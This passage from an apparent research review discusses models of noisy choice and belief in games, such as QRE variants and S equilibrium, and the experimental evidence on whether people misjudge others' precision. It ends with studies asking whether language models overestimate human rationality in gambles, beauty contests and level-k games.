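Another model, random belief equilibrium, lets individual beliefs be wrong but keeps them right on average. Goeree and Louis credit it to James Friedman and Claudio Mezzetti (2005). Each player's belief is drawn at random from a distribution around a central set of choice probabilities. Players best respond exactly to these beliefs, and their average choices must equal those central probabilities.

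Ordinary experience seems unlikely to give players the knowledge that SQRE assumes, because someone who had watched enough opponents to learn how each type plays would also have learned how common the types are. The assumption makes more sense when a player moves to a new population. For example, a chess player may have a good idea of how people at each rating play but not know the ratings at an unfamiliar club.

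Knowing how each type chooses also rules out surprisingly little. Return to the example game from the first section, and suppose the following players are each certain which type they face:

- A Row with λ = 2 expects a coin-flipping Column and chooses U 95 percent of the time.
- A Column with λ = 20 expects that Row and almost never chooses L.
- A Row with λ = 20 expects that Column and almost never chooses U.
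- A Column with λ = 21 expects the Row with λ = 20 and almost always chooses L.

All of these players can exist in one SQRE, because each responds correctly to the type they expect. If we add a Row with λ = 1, that player chooses U 98 percent of the time when certain of facing the Column with λ = 21, and 27 percent of the time when certain of facing the Column with λ = 20. No belief could move this Row's choices much outside that range.

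TQRE narrows this range by restricting the errors in players' beliefs, but it requires something else to be common knowledge. Rogers and colleagues assume that everyone knows the function θ, which limits the types that each type can imagine. Taken literally, this assumption means that a player knows how the most precise types behave but can't imagine that they exist. In practice the player never uses this knowledge, because they assign zero probability to types above their limit.

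In noisy introspection, players need to agree only about the game. Row's chain of conjectures contains Row's own guesses about Column, and Column's guesses may be quite different. When researchers give everyone the same μ0 and t, they assume that people are alike, but not that people know they are alike.

Mistakes deep in the chain also matter less when noise grows at each step. Suppose Row misjudges by ten percentage points the probability that Column thinks Row assigns to L. In the example game, this error can change Row's probability of choosing U by up to about 5 points if noise is constant at μ = 1, but by less than 1 point if noise starts at μ0 = 1 and doubles at each step.

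Rogers and colleagues suggest that noisy introspection can be seen as adding downward-looking beliefs to a QRE-like model, while Goeree and Louis write that it doesn't assume such beliefs. Both descriptions are defensible, because players who share one chain never think that others are more precise than they are, but they needn't think that others belong to a lower type. Their conjectures are noisy because predicting someone else is hard, even when that person is just as capable.

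### When nobody knows the distribution of noise

Liu and Maccheroni assume that players are rational given their private disturbances, that there is common belief in this rationality, and that the distribution of disturbances is common knowledge. Every QRE is consistent with these assumptions, but other choice probabilities may be too.

Their example of a setting where people might know the distribution is a vaccination campaign during a new pandemic. An individual's health is private, but public statistics show how common various conditions are. Health workers are more vulnerable than other people, and members of both groups would rather have the other group get vaccinated. The payoffs are as follows, with the health worker's first:

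| | Other person unvaccinated | Other person vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Health worker unvaccinated** | 0, 1 | 7, 2 |
| **Health worker vaccinated** | 1, 16 | 3, 4 |

At λ = 0.5, about 60 percent of health workers and 3 percent of other people get vaccinated in the QRE. Liu and Maccheroni show that this is the only outcome consistent with their assumptions, because the two sides' choices reinforce each other in pairs. If at least some health workers are sure to stay unvaccinated, more of the other people will get vaccinated, which leads more health workers to stay unvaccinated. In the same way, health workers getting vaccinated and other people staying unvaccinated reinforce each other. Each pair of choices settles at the probabilities of a QRE, and since this game has only one QRE, both pairs settle at the same one.

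Matching pennies has no such pairs. A minimum probability of L makes U more attractive, U makes R more attractive, R makes D more attractive, and D makes L more attractive. Each minimum therefore depends on all the others, and whether the process ends at the QRE depends on the noise. In ordinary matching pennies with a prize of 1 and disturbances spread evenly between −2 and 2, the minimum probability of each action rises from 28 to 40 to 45 percent and eventually to the QRE of 50 percent.

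Liu and Maccheroni also prove that no such pairs exist in two-player games where every action's appeal depends on what the opponent does and either player has more than two actions. They conclude that their assumptions generally allow other outcomes besides QRE. Many of the experiments in this report use games with three or more actions, so participants could have failed to play a QRE even if they had known the distribution of noise and trusted each other to be rational.

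If players don't know the distribution, common belief in rationality barely restricts what they can expect. Row may think that most Columns have disturbances that strongly favour L, or that most have disturbances that strongly favour R, and either belief is consistent with every Column being rational. Row can therefore hold any expectation about Column. In the example game with λ = 1, the probability of U could be anywhere from 27 to 98 percent. Further reasoning would never narrow this range, which is the same one SQRE allowed when players could hold any beliefs about types. Common knowledge of how each type chooses therefore doesn't replace knowledge of how common the types are.

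But players may not need to know the distribution exactly. Suppose both players in the example game have λ = 1, but it is common knowledge only that everyone's λ is between 0.5 and 1. Repeating the elimination with this wider range of possible beliefs leaves Row choosing U between 68 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent in the QRE. A rough shared idea of how noisy people are is enough for a fairly good prediction here, as long as there is enough noise for the effects of mistaken beliefs to fade.

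## Can data tell a wrong belief from a noisy choice?

Most estimates of attributed precision, including Weizsäcker's, infer what people believe from what they choose. Suppose a researcher sees Row choose U 80 percent of the time in the example game. If Row expects L with probability q, U is better than D by 5q − 1, so a logit Row chooses U 80 percent of the time whenever

λ × (5q − 1) = ln 4 = 1.39.

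A Row with λ = 1 must then expect L 48 percent of the time, and a Row with λ = 2 must expect it 34 percent of the time. To find the precision each Row attributes to Column, we again assume that Row thinks Column knows Row's λ and what Row expects. Row then thinks Column expects U 80 percent of the time, which makes R better than L by 0.6 for Column. The Row with λ = 1 must therefore attribute a precision of 0.15 to Column, and the Row with λ = 2 must attribute 1.12.

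If Column's true λ is 1.12, the Row with λ = 2 is exactly right about Column's precision, while the Row with λ = 1 underestimates it by a factor of more than seven. Both Rows choose U equally often, and a Column who anticipates this plays the same way against either of them. The researcher therefore can't tell the two Rows apart from choices in this game, however many plays are observed.

Other observations can separate them:

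| | λ = 1, attributes 0.15 | λ = 2, attributes 1.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses U in the example game | 80% | 80% |
| Expects L | 48% | 34% |
| Takes the larger of two sure amounts, 1 apart | 73% | 88% |
| Chooses U after Column's payoffs double | 78% | 70% |

A choice between sure amounts involves no opponent, so it measures Row's own precision. Doubling Column's payoffs has the same effect as doubling the precision Row attributes to Column, so it changes Row's choices little if Row thinks Column chooses almost at random. The resulting gap of eight percentage points is only about twice the standard error of a frequency estimated from 100 choices.

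Using a second game requires λ to stay the same across games, and Zhu and colleagues found that it varies a good deal. Asking Row for a belief avoids this problem, but only if Row acted on the stated belief. The calculation also assumes that the logit formula is correct.

### How much can noise explain?

Without the logit formula, QRE may be consistent with any behavior. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that if the private disturbances behind players' choices can follow any distribution, QRE can produce any choice probabilities in a single game.

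Suppose Column chooses L 39 percent of the time, so that U is better for Row by 0.95, but Row chooses U only 10 percent of the time. A badly wrong belief could explain this, but so could a disturbance that makes D more attractive by 1 in 90 percent of plays and less attractive by 9 in the rest. The disturbance averages zero, and a Row with correct beliefs who maximises payoff plus disturbance will choose D 90 percent of the time.

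The usual remedy is to require that players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and choose an action more often when its payoff rises. QRE with these restrictions is called regular QRE. In the example game, it requires the probability of U to be above 50 percent and the probability of L to be between 20 and 50 percent. These ranges cover 15 percent of all possible pairs of probabilities and exclude the Row player who chooses U 10 percent of the time.

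Even so, average choices can't show whether the noise is in people's actions or in their beliefs. Friedman's *Stochastic Equilibria* includes a model called noisy belief equilibrium, in which players always choose the best response to their beliefs, but those beliefs fluctuate. Each time Row plays, she draws a belief about the probability of L from a distribution whose median is Column's true probability. The distribution shifts upwards if Column chooses L more often. Row chooses U whenever her belief is above 20 percent, so if four fifths of her beliefs are above that, she chooses U 80 percent of the time. She makes no errors in choosing and has no systematic bias in her beliefs.

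*Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2024) reports that noisy belief equilibrium allows exactly the same 15 percent of outcomes as regular QRE. Average choices cannot distinguish the two models, even across a series of games that differ only in the size of Row's big prize. A model with noise in both beliefs and choices allows 51 percent.

Other kinds of game distinguish wrong beliefs from noisy choices. A player with noise only in their beliefs always takes the larger of two sure amounts, and plays the same way if every payoff doubles. The second prediction fits McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's finding that paying people more for the same game had little of the effect that logit QRE predicts.

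### Fitting one precision to many people

Researchers often fit a single λ to the choices of a whole group. Suppose half the group has λ = 0.5 and the other half has λ = 5, for an average of 2.75. When one of two actions is better by 0.1, the group's choices match those of a single player with λ = 2.72. When it is better by 1, the matching λ is 1.44, and when it is better by 3, it is 0.77. The matching λ falls because players with λ = 5 almost never make mistakes when the payoff difference is large, so nearly all the mistakes come from players with λ = 0.5.

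In *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, Golman (2011) proves that with two actions of unequal value, the single λ that matches a mixed group's choices is always below the group's average λ. Ignoring differences between people therefore makes them look less rational than they are.

The same effect can make correct beliefs look wrong. Someone who knew exactly how this group chooses between actions whose payoffs differ by 1 would act as if every member had a λ of 1.44. A researcher who had measured each member separately would compare this with the average of 2.75 and conclude that the person underestimates others' precision by almost half. This could explain a twofold or threefold gap between true and attributed precision, but hardly the hundredfold gap that Wright and Leyton-Brown found in their first model.

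With three or more actions, a single λ may not match the group even within one game. In a logit response, the relative frequency of two actions depends only on the difference between their payoffs, so adding a third action doesn't change it. In the mixed group, people choose an action worth 1 about 4.2 times as often as an action worth 0 when only those two are available. If we add a third action worth 3, nearly all the precise players switch to it, and this ratio falls to about 1.6.

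*Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (Golman, 2011) shows that a single imaginary player can represent such a population, but that player does not use the logit formula. In games with enough actions, the player's disturbances can't be independent and identically distributed across actions. The imaginary player shares the basic regularities of the real ones. If everyone in the group chooses better actions more often than worse ones, the imaginary player does too.

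### A test that needs a belief

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, test QRE without choosing a formula for the noise. They assume only that the disturbances keep the same distribution when the payoffs of a game change. If action j's expected payoff changes by Δu_j between two games and its probability changes by Δπ_j, QRE then requires

Σ_j Δu_j × Δπ_j ≥ 0.

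With two actions, this means an action can't become less common when its advantage grows. With three or more, similar inequalities apply to longer cycles of games, which start and end with the same game.

Melo and colleagues had 96 students play two to four matching games with three actions per player. The students played each game for 10 or 20 rounds, with a new partner each time, and took both roles over the session. When the researchers pooled everyone's choices, they clearly rejected QRE, with a test statistic of 68 against a cut-off of 30. All the violations came from the Row role, the only one whose payoffs differed between games.

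To test one person at a time, they had to decide what that person believed about the opponents, because expected payoffs depend on it. They tried three possibilities:

| Belief assigned to the person | Fail the test as Row | Fail the test as Column |
|---|---|---|
| Others play as this person does in their role | 20 of 96 | 18 of 96 |
| What opponents actually did | 7 of 96 | 16 of 96 |
| What the person said they expected | 5 of 59 | 10 of 61 |

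The assigned belief matters most for Row, where the failure rate ranges from 7 to 21 percent. Melo and colleagues consider their results largely robust, since most people pass whatever belief they are assigned. But passing is weak evidence for QRE here, because people on average violated between 33 and 45 percent of the inequalities, usually by amounts too small to distinguish from chance with so few choices.

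The last two lines of the table come closest to separating wrong beliefs from noisy choices. A student can fail the test against opponents' actual play because of a wrong belief or an erratic response, but can fail the test against their own stated belief only because of an erratic response. The failure rates are nearly the same, so this experiment gives no sign that wrong beliefs were the problem. But the stated beliefs may not be very accurate, because the students were not paid for reporting them carefully.

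### Asking the same person five times

Friedman and Ward repeatedly asked people for their beliefs and paid them for accuracy. They used six versions of the example game, with the big prize ranging from 4 times the small one to a twentieth of it. In their main treatment, 110 students played each version twice. The students then played each version five more times, each time first stating how likely they thought the other player was to make each choice. These beliefs were about choices that others had already made in the first stage, and nobody received feedback, so the students had nothing new to learn between answers.

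People's answers still varied. For the same game, a Row player's highest and lowest answers differed by 25 percentage points on average, and a Column player's by 21. The answers predicted choices, so the variation wasn't just careless reporting. When a Column player's stated belief rose by one point, the probability of the action it favoured rose by 0.4 to 1 point.

Friedman and Ward then predicted each person's choices in two ways. One prediction held the person's belief fixed at its median and allowed noisy choices. The other let the belief vary as reported and assumed exact best responses. For Row players, both missed the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. For Column players, the errors were 13 points with noisy choices and 16 with noisy beliefs. Treating every choice as a coin flip would have missed by 36 points for Row players and 41 for Column players. Noise in beliefs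 explains about as much as noise in actions. When a researcher fits λ to choices alone, the estimate reflects both kinds of noise, so it understates how reliably people choose when they don't have to predict anyone.

The 2019 version of Friedman and Ward's paper reported systematic violations of the standard assumptions about both choices and beliefs. In the 2024 revision, they reject only the assumption that beliefs are unbiased. Row players' beliefs were close to Column players' actual choices. Column players overwhelmingly expected Row to choose U when the prize was large and D when it was small, but Row players' choices stayed fairly close to an even split.

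This bias is the opposite of the one Weizsäcker estimated. Column players may overestimate Row's precision, or they may overlook that Row thinks about them, and this thinking makes Row's choices more even. Friedman and Ward favour an explanation of the second kind. They suggest that Row's unusual payoff catches both players' attention, and that Row then has to consider how Column will react to it. Row players took longer to answer, and they reasoned more deeply in other games that everyone played in both roles. Since Friedman and Ward assigned the roles at random, being Row seems to have caused the deeper reasoning.

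### Prizes that count for less than their face value

Row players also seemed to undervalue the big prize. When it was four times the small one, they should have favoured U if they thought L was more than 20 percent likely, but they began to favour it only at about 35 percent. This makes sense if the big prize was worth only 1.86 times the small one to them.

A researcher who overlooks this could draw the wrong conclusion about beliefs. If the big prize counts as 1.86 instead of 4, the Row with λ = 2 who correctly expects L 34 percent of the time chooses U 48 percent of the time instead of 80. A researcher who took the prize at face value would think that Row was choosing at random or greatly overestimating Column's precision.

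Friedman and Ward paid people in chances of winning 10 dollars, which should remove ordinary risk aversion, so they don't attribute the undervaluation to it. In games played for cash, risk aversion has the same effect, and Goeree, Holt and Palfrey used it to explain why QRE overshoots in Ochs's games.

One way to avoid this problem is to use games in which a player can receive only two amounts. Undervaluing the larger amount then only shrinks the differences between actions, as a lower λ would, and doesn't change which action is better. Column's payoffs in the example game have this property. Melo and colleagues used games that come close to it, since most of the payoffs are either 10 or 30. Their results hardly changed when they repeated their tests with various degrees of risk aversion.

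### Does asking change the answer?

Stated beliefs are useful only if asking for them doesn't change how people play, and in Friedman and Ward's experiment it did. After stating a belief, Row players chose the action with the salient prize less often than in the first stage. A separate group of 54 students played both stages without stating beliefs, and their choices didn't change between stages. Friedman and Ward conclude that asking for beliefs affected Row players' choices, probably by making them think harder about Column. Column players' choices changed little. An earlier study by Rutström and Wilcox also found that asking affected only the player with the uneven payoffs.

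Row may therefore think Column is more precise after stating a belief than if no one had asked for one. If so, studies that ask for beliefs will tend to show less underestimation of opponents' precision than occurs in ordinary play.

### Beliefs in thirteen games

In *S Equilibrium*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) collected beliefs in a wider variety of games. Their 141 participants played thirteen games between them, each with three actions per player. Each game lasted 7 or 15 rounds, and people saw their opponents' choices after each round. In all thirteen games, average beliefs differed significantly from average choices, and people underestimated how often the most common action was chosen. In one game, people chose the same action 91 percent of the time, but on average they expected it only 56 percent of the time.

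We would expect this if people underestimated each other's precision. Errors in reporting could also produce it, because someone who thinks an action has a 95 percent chance can overstate that chance by at most 5 points but understate it by far more. Only 3.7 percent of the beliefs were ones a level-k player would hold, partly because people seldom reported certainty, as in the 11–20 game.

One of the thirteen games provides unusually direct evidence that players' beliefs are wrong. The game is symmetric, and the table gives the chooser's payoffs.

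| Choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C | People | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 10 | 6% | 25% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 88% | 52% |
| C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 6% | 23% |

B is better than C only if the other player is more likely to choose A than C. Suppose B is the most common choice and everyone knows it. C then has a higher payoff than A, so players who choose better actions more often will choose C more often than A. But that makes C better than B, so C should be the most common choice. Therefore, B cannot be the most common choice in any regular QRE, however noisy the players are. Golman's result implies that this remains true even if precision varies between people.

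Wrong beliefs remove the contradiction but don't fully explain the choices. Under the average belief, B is worth 81.6 and C is worth 81.2, a difference too small to make a moderately noisy player choose B 88 percent of the time. Individual players may have held beliefs that favoured B more strongly, but only 54 percent of the choices in this game were best responses to the player's own stated belief.

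### Beliefs that are good enough

Noisy belief equilibrium lets individual beliefs be wrong but requires the median belief to be correct, and the median belief of Friedman and Ward's Column players was not. Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium requires only that a player's beliefs rank the player's own actions correctly. They argue that such beliefs give the player no reason to change.

Goeree and García-Pola think M equilibrium restricts beliefs too much and choices too little. It requires players to rank even their bad actions correctly, which takes calculations they have little reason to make. But if one action always pays 10 dollars and the other always pays nothing, it allows players to choose the better one barely more than half the time.

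In S equilibrium, a belief only has to identify the right best action. Players must choose every worse action less than ε times as often as the best one, where ε is between 0 and 1. In the example game with ε = 0.5, Row must choose U more than 67 percent of the time, and Column must choose L between 20 and 33 percent of the time. These ranges cover about 4 percent of all possible pairs of probabilities. As ε approaches 1, their share grows to the 15 percent that regular QRE allows.

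In the thirteen games, 78 percent of stated beliefs implied the same best action as people's actual choices. With one value of ε for all the games, S equilibrium captured 58 percent of the observed choices with regions that covered 5 percent of the possible outcomes on average. Regular QRE captured 59 percent, but its regions covered 21 percent of the outcomes. The comparison favours S equilibrium somewhat, since Goeree and García-Pola could fit ε to the data, while regular QRE has no parameter that shrinks its region. But S equilibrium also predicted games left out of the fitting better than logit QRE did.

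In the example game, S equilibrium and M equilibrium both allow any belief that makes U the better choice, so neither model can show which of the two Rows at the start of this section is wrong about Column. They also can't predict that doubling Column's payoffs would reduce one Row's rate of playing U to 70 percent and the other's only to 78 percent.

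## Do language models overestimate how rational people are?

A large language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Researchers have begun to use these models in place of people in experiments, which works only if the models choose as people do. They can also ask a model to predict what a person will do, as Friedman and Ward asked their participants to do. If the model predicts that people will pick the option with the highest expected payoff more often than they actually do, it overestimates their precision.

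### Forecasting people's gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared such forecasts with people's real choices on 9,831 problems from an existing data set. Each problem offered two gambles with stated prizes and probabilities, and at least 15 people had answered it. Five models from 2024 forecast which gamble a person would choose, and four of them also chose for themselves. The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The "better" gamble is the one with the higher expected value.

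| Model | Forecasts, correlation with the better gamble | Forecasts, correlation with people's choices | Own choices, correlation with the better gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

All five models expected people to follow expected value more closely than they did, but only when the models could reason before answering. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the better gamble. When the models had to answer at once, the correlation between their forecasts and the better gamble was only 0.18 to 0.41.

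Part of the gap arises because the models had to name the gamble that a person would choose. If people have λ = 1 and one gamble is better by 1, they choose it 73 percent of the time, but a forecaster who knew this should still name that gamble every time. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking what percentage of people would choose each gamble. The forecasts of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o still had a correlation of 0.85 with the better gamble. Their forecasts had a root-mean-square error of about 35 percentage points, compared with 40 when the models had to name one gamble.

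The instructions may also have led the models to predict rational choices. They described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which, taken literally, means picking the gamble with the higher expected value. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to forecast a monkey's choices. These forecasts followed expected value less closely than its forecasts for people did, and they matched people's actual choices better (a correlation of 0.63 instead of about 0.54).

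The models also seem to misjudge how people value gambles, as well as how precisely they choose. Liu and colleagues' error scores imply that GPT-4o named the better gamble in 97 percent of the problems, while most people chose the better one in only about 74 percent. If people responded to expected value with some noise, the majority would almost always favour the better gamble. The majority favoured the worse one in about a quarter of the problems, so people must have been valuing the gambles by something other than expected value alone. Psychologists have long known, for example, that people tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain and avoid them when the chance is larger. A model that ignores this will make bad forecasts even if it is right about how consistently people choose.

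GPT-4o's forecasts of other people's choices were about as close to expected value as its own choices. This resembles the self-centred beliefs in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's model, in which players think everyone else is as precise as they are.

People may make a similar mistake with gambles. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which people expected others' choices to follow expected value more closely than their own did. In games, by contrast, Weizsäcker and others found that people act as if they underestimate each other's precision. Both findings could hold if people easily imagine facing someone else's gamble but often neglect an opponent's payoffs. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, so we can't tell from their experiment whether models or people overestimate others' rationality more.

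### Working backwards from choices

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models infer preferences from choices as people do. They used an earlier experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, picking a bag with a black sweet over another with four different sweets is strong evidence of liking black ones, while taking the only bag available is no evidence.

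After step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o produced a ranking that correlated at 0.97 with people's and 0.95 with a rational model's. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlations fell to 0.87 with people's ranking and at most 0.74 with the rational models'. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' answers, like people's, reflect an expectation that others act rationally.

But the "rational" chooser in these calculations follows a logit response with λ fixed at 1, so it makes mistakes. Agreement with this model therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o expects error-free choices. A ranking is also a weak measure of how precise GPT-4o thinks choosers are because, at any λ above 0, choosing one sweet over four is stronger evidence of a preference than taking the only bag. The experiment shows that GPT-4o draws sensible conclusions from choices, as people do, but it gives little idea of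 how many mistakes either expects.

### More precise models

Later studies of newer models mostly measure how the models themselves choose. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits a four-parameter choice model to people and to several language models. Most of the language models resembled people in their attitude to risk and weighting of probabilities. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were almost perfectly predictable, while people chose nearly at random between gambles with losses. A reasoning model that assumed people choose as it does would greatly overestimate their precision, but these results don't show whether reasoning models assume this.

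Not all models are so consistent. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), DeepSeek and one of OpenAI's models chose almost deterministically, but the others varied their choices, as people did. All the models distorted probabilities more than people did. Whether newer models are more rational than people depends on the task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models become more human-like in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

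### A guessing game

A language model's move in a game might reveal what it expects of other players. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and everyone else picks at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. Someone who expects others to guess 33 should guess 22, and so on down to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

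They asked five models to play 16 versions of the game, 50 times each, and described the opponents as the participants in earlier experiments. The table gives the average guesses in three versions with 18 players and a fraction of two thirds.

| | Undergraduates from various faculties | First-year economics students | Audience at game theory conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average guess | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
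| Two thirds of that average | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

Most models guessed lower than the people they replaced, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. That conclusion compares the models' beliefs with people's beliefs, but the average participant judged the others poorly. Against undergraduates who guess 36.7 on average, the best guess is about 24.5. The two GPT models guessed within three points of that, while the average undergraduate guessed 12 points too high.

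The second row of the table is therefore a better benchmark than the first. A model that overestimates its opponents' reasoning should guess below two thirds of their average. All five models did this against the undergraduates, though the GPT models were only slightly below. But four of the five guessed too high against the economics students, and three guessed too high against the conference audience, as if they underestimated these opponents. Only Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low against all three groups.

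A model may guess far below the best guess without holding a wrong belief about people, because the game is a textbook example and the model may be giving the textbook answer. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the explanations that came with the guesses. In 61 percent of its 800 explanations, Llama 4 Maverick either stated the equilibrium of 0 or reasoned towards it without end, compared with 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama's very low guesses may therefore reflect what it had learned of game theory more than what it expected from undergraduates.

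A model might also assume that the other players are language models, despite the description. That would be a reason to guess low, since people also guess lower against language models than against other people, as a later section discusses. The instructions told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills and education. A model that guesses lower against a conference audience may therefore be playing the role of a game theorist as well as expecting to face game theorists.

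In the two-player versions, a guess can be wrong whatever the model believes about its opponent. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so the lower guess wins and 0 can never do worse than another number. Yet the models guessed between 19 and 26 on average against a first-year student, and none of their explanations identified 0 as the safe choice. GPT-4o mini, for example, supposed that students might guess around 50, worked out that two thirds of this is 33, went one step further and chose 22. This reasoning suits a large group, but with two players 0 is a best choice whatever the other player guesses.

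### Recall or reasoning?

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes a general explanation for why models and people play familiar games differently. It treats a person's choice as the sum of a strategic answer, such as the Nash equilibrium, and a deviation that arises because people can't do all the calculations. The strategic answer appears in a language model's training text, so the model can reproduce it without doing the calculations, and its choice lacks the deviation. If this is right, a model's low guess in the beauty contest may not reflect any belief about people.

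This is a hypothesis, and Teo's paper reports no experiment to test it. It is also hard to refute as stated, because the strategic answer can be a Nash equilibrium, a level-k choice or even a QRE, depending on the game. Texts that explain the equilibrium of the beauty contest often also report what people guessed, so a model that relies on recall could just as easily reproduce the human average. Recalling one fixed answer also can't explain why the models in the table guessed differently against different opponents.

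Teo suggests checking whether a model plays the same way when the game is reworded. Alekseenko and colleagues had already reworded the beauty contest as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. Against the undergraduates, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed within two points of their earlier averages. GPT-4o mini's guess rose from 22 to 29, and Llama 4 Maverick put in no stones. But the arithmetic was the same, so a model could still have recognised the game.

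In a second paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Teo ran an experiment with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. In one game, a public goods game, four players each get 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains from it but the contributor loses. People usually start by contributing about half and then give less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. However, they didn't stop giving in an announced last round, when a player had nothing left to gain from cooperating.

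Teo takes this as evidence that the models reproduce learned behavior for a type of game instead of reasoning through the specific game they are given. However, Qwen 2.5 is an old family of models, and other models behave differently. Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which cooperation collapsed in the last round.

Two other studies support a role for recall. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, report that models played much worse when Nie and colleagues replaced well-known games with randomly generated payoff tables. When Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of familiar games, models kept choosing the action that had been right before the change.

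### Games with a different action for each level

Zhang and Sarkar designed games that models can't have memorised, where each level of reasoning leads to a different action. In one, a version of the 11–20 game, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player, or 8 for asking for exactly one less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

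The models tested were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the first three chose the matching action in about 90 percent of trials of this game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 49 percent, but it was within one level in 99 percent. Against deeper opponents, it usually reasoned correctly but stopped one step too early. Recall can't easily explain these results, so these models can evidently reason about an opponent step by step. The results don't show how deeply the models expect people to reason, because the instructions gave the opponents' levels.

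In another condition, the models saw 30 earlier choices by the opponent and had to work out the level themselves. A program generated these choices with a logit response, so the opponent made mistakes. With λ = 10 and payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the models matched the level in 80 to 91 percent of trials of the modified 11–20 game. They did much worse in the other games, matching the level in under 3 percent of trials of a game where two players divide a sum.

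Zhang and Sarkar count it as a failure when a model doesn't choose the action one level above its opponent's. A level-9 opponent usually asks for 52, so the right answer by this rule is 50. In 64 of 80 trials, the models asked for 70 instead, even though they had identified the opponent almost perfectly. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 choice.

Their own formula suggests a better explanation. With λ = 10, a level-9 opponent asks for 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, while 70 is certain. A player who expects the opponent to keep making mistakes does better taking the 70. A level-8 opponent asks for 54 about 84 percent of the time, so asking for 52 earns about 72 on average, which is more than 70. The models followed the scoring rule closely against opponents at levels 1 to 8 and departed from it at level 9, where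 noise made the prescribed choice worth less than the certain 70. Players with common knowledge of noise would behave this way, though the match could also be a coincidence. Noise doesn't obviously explain the models' other departure from the rule, against level-0 opponents, where they identified the opponent correctly but chose an action several steps beyond the right one.

The problem is worse at λ = 1, where a level-1 opponent asks for 68 only 10 percent of the time and asking for 66, the prescribed answer, earns less than asking for 70. Low scores in these trials don't show that the models misjudged their opponents, because a model that ignored the noise would have scored better than one that allowed for it.

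### When a move doesn't match the belief

Inferring a belief from a move assumes that the model acts on its belief. In Zhang and Sarkar's first condition, the models' stated expectations matched their actions at nearly every level. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports the opposite for repeated games. In about 95 percent of games, the three models it studied would have earned more by best-responding to their own beliefs about the opponent, which the researchers extracted from inside the models. The same pattern held for beliefs that the models stated in words.

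Even when a model acts on its beliefs, those beliefs can be wrong. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines games against programmed opponents, including tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. After almost half of its rounds against tit for tat, the model was wrong about its opponent's strategy. When it identified the strategy correctly, it learned to cooperate.

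These opponents were programs, so the results don't show whether models overestimate people. Liu and colleagues' forecasts are about real people but not about games. Alekseenko and colleagues had people's guesses for comparison but didn't ask the models for a separate forecast. A stronger test would be to ask a model how people will play a game, record its own move, and compare the forecast with what people did. Without the forecast, we can't tell whether a model that chooses 22 in the beauty contest predicted that people would guess 33 or, for example, repeated a number common in its training data.

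### Models that play worse than people

If models do predict that people will choose as the models would, they will overestimate people only where they play better than people, and often they don't. Alekseenko and colleagues also compared older Llama models of different sizes with the undergraduates who had guessed 36.7 on average. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, guessed 53, the one with 8 billion guessed 42.5, and the largest, with 405 billion, guessed 17.7. Their paper also cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which models reasoned less deeply than people in the 11–20 game.

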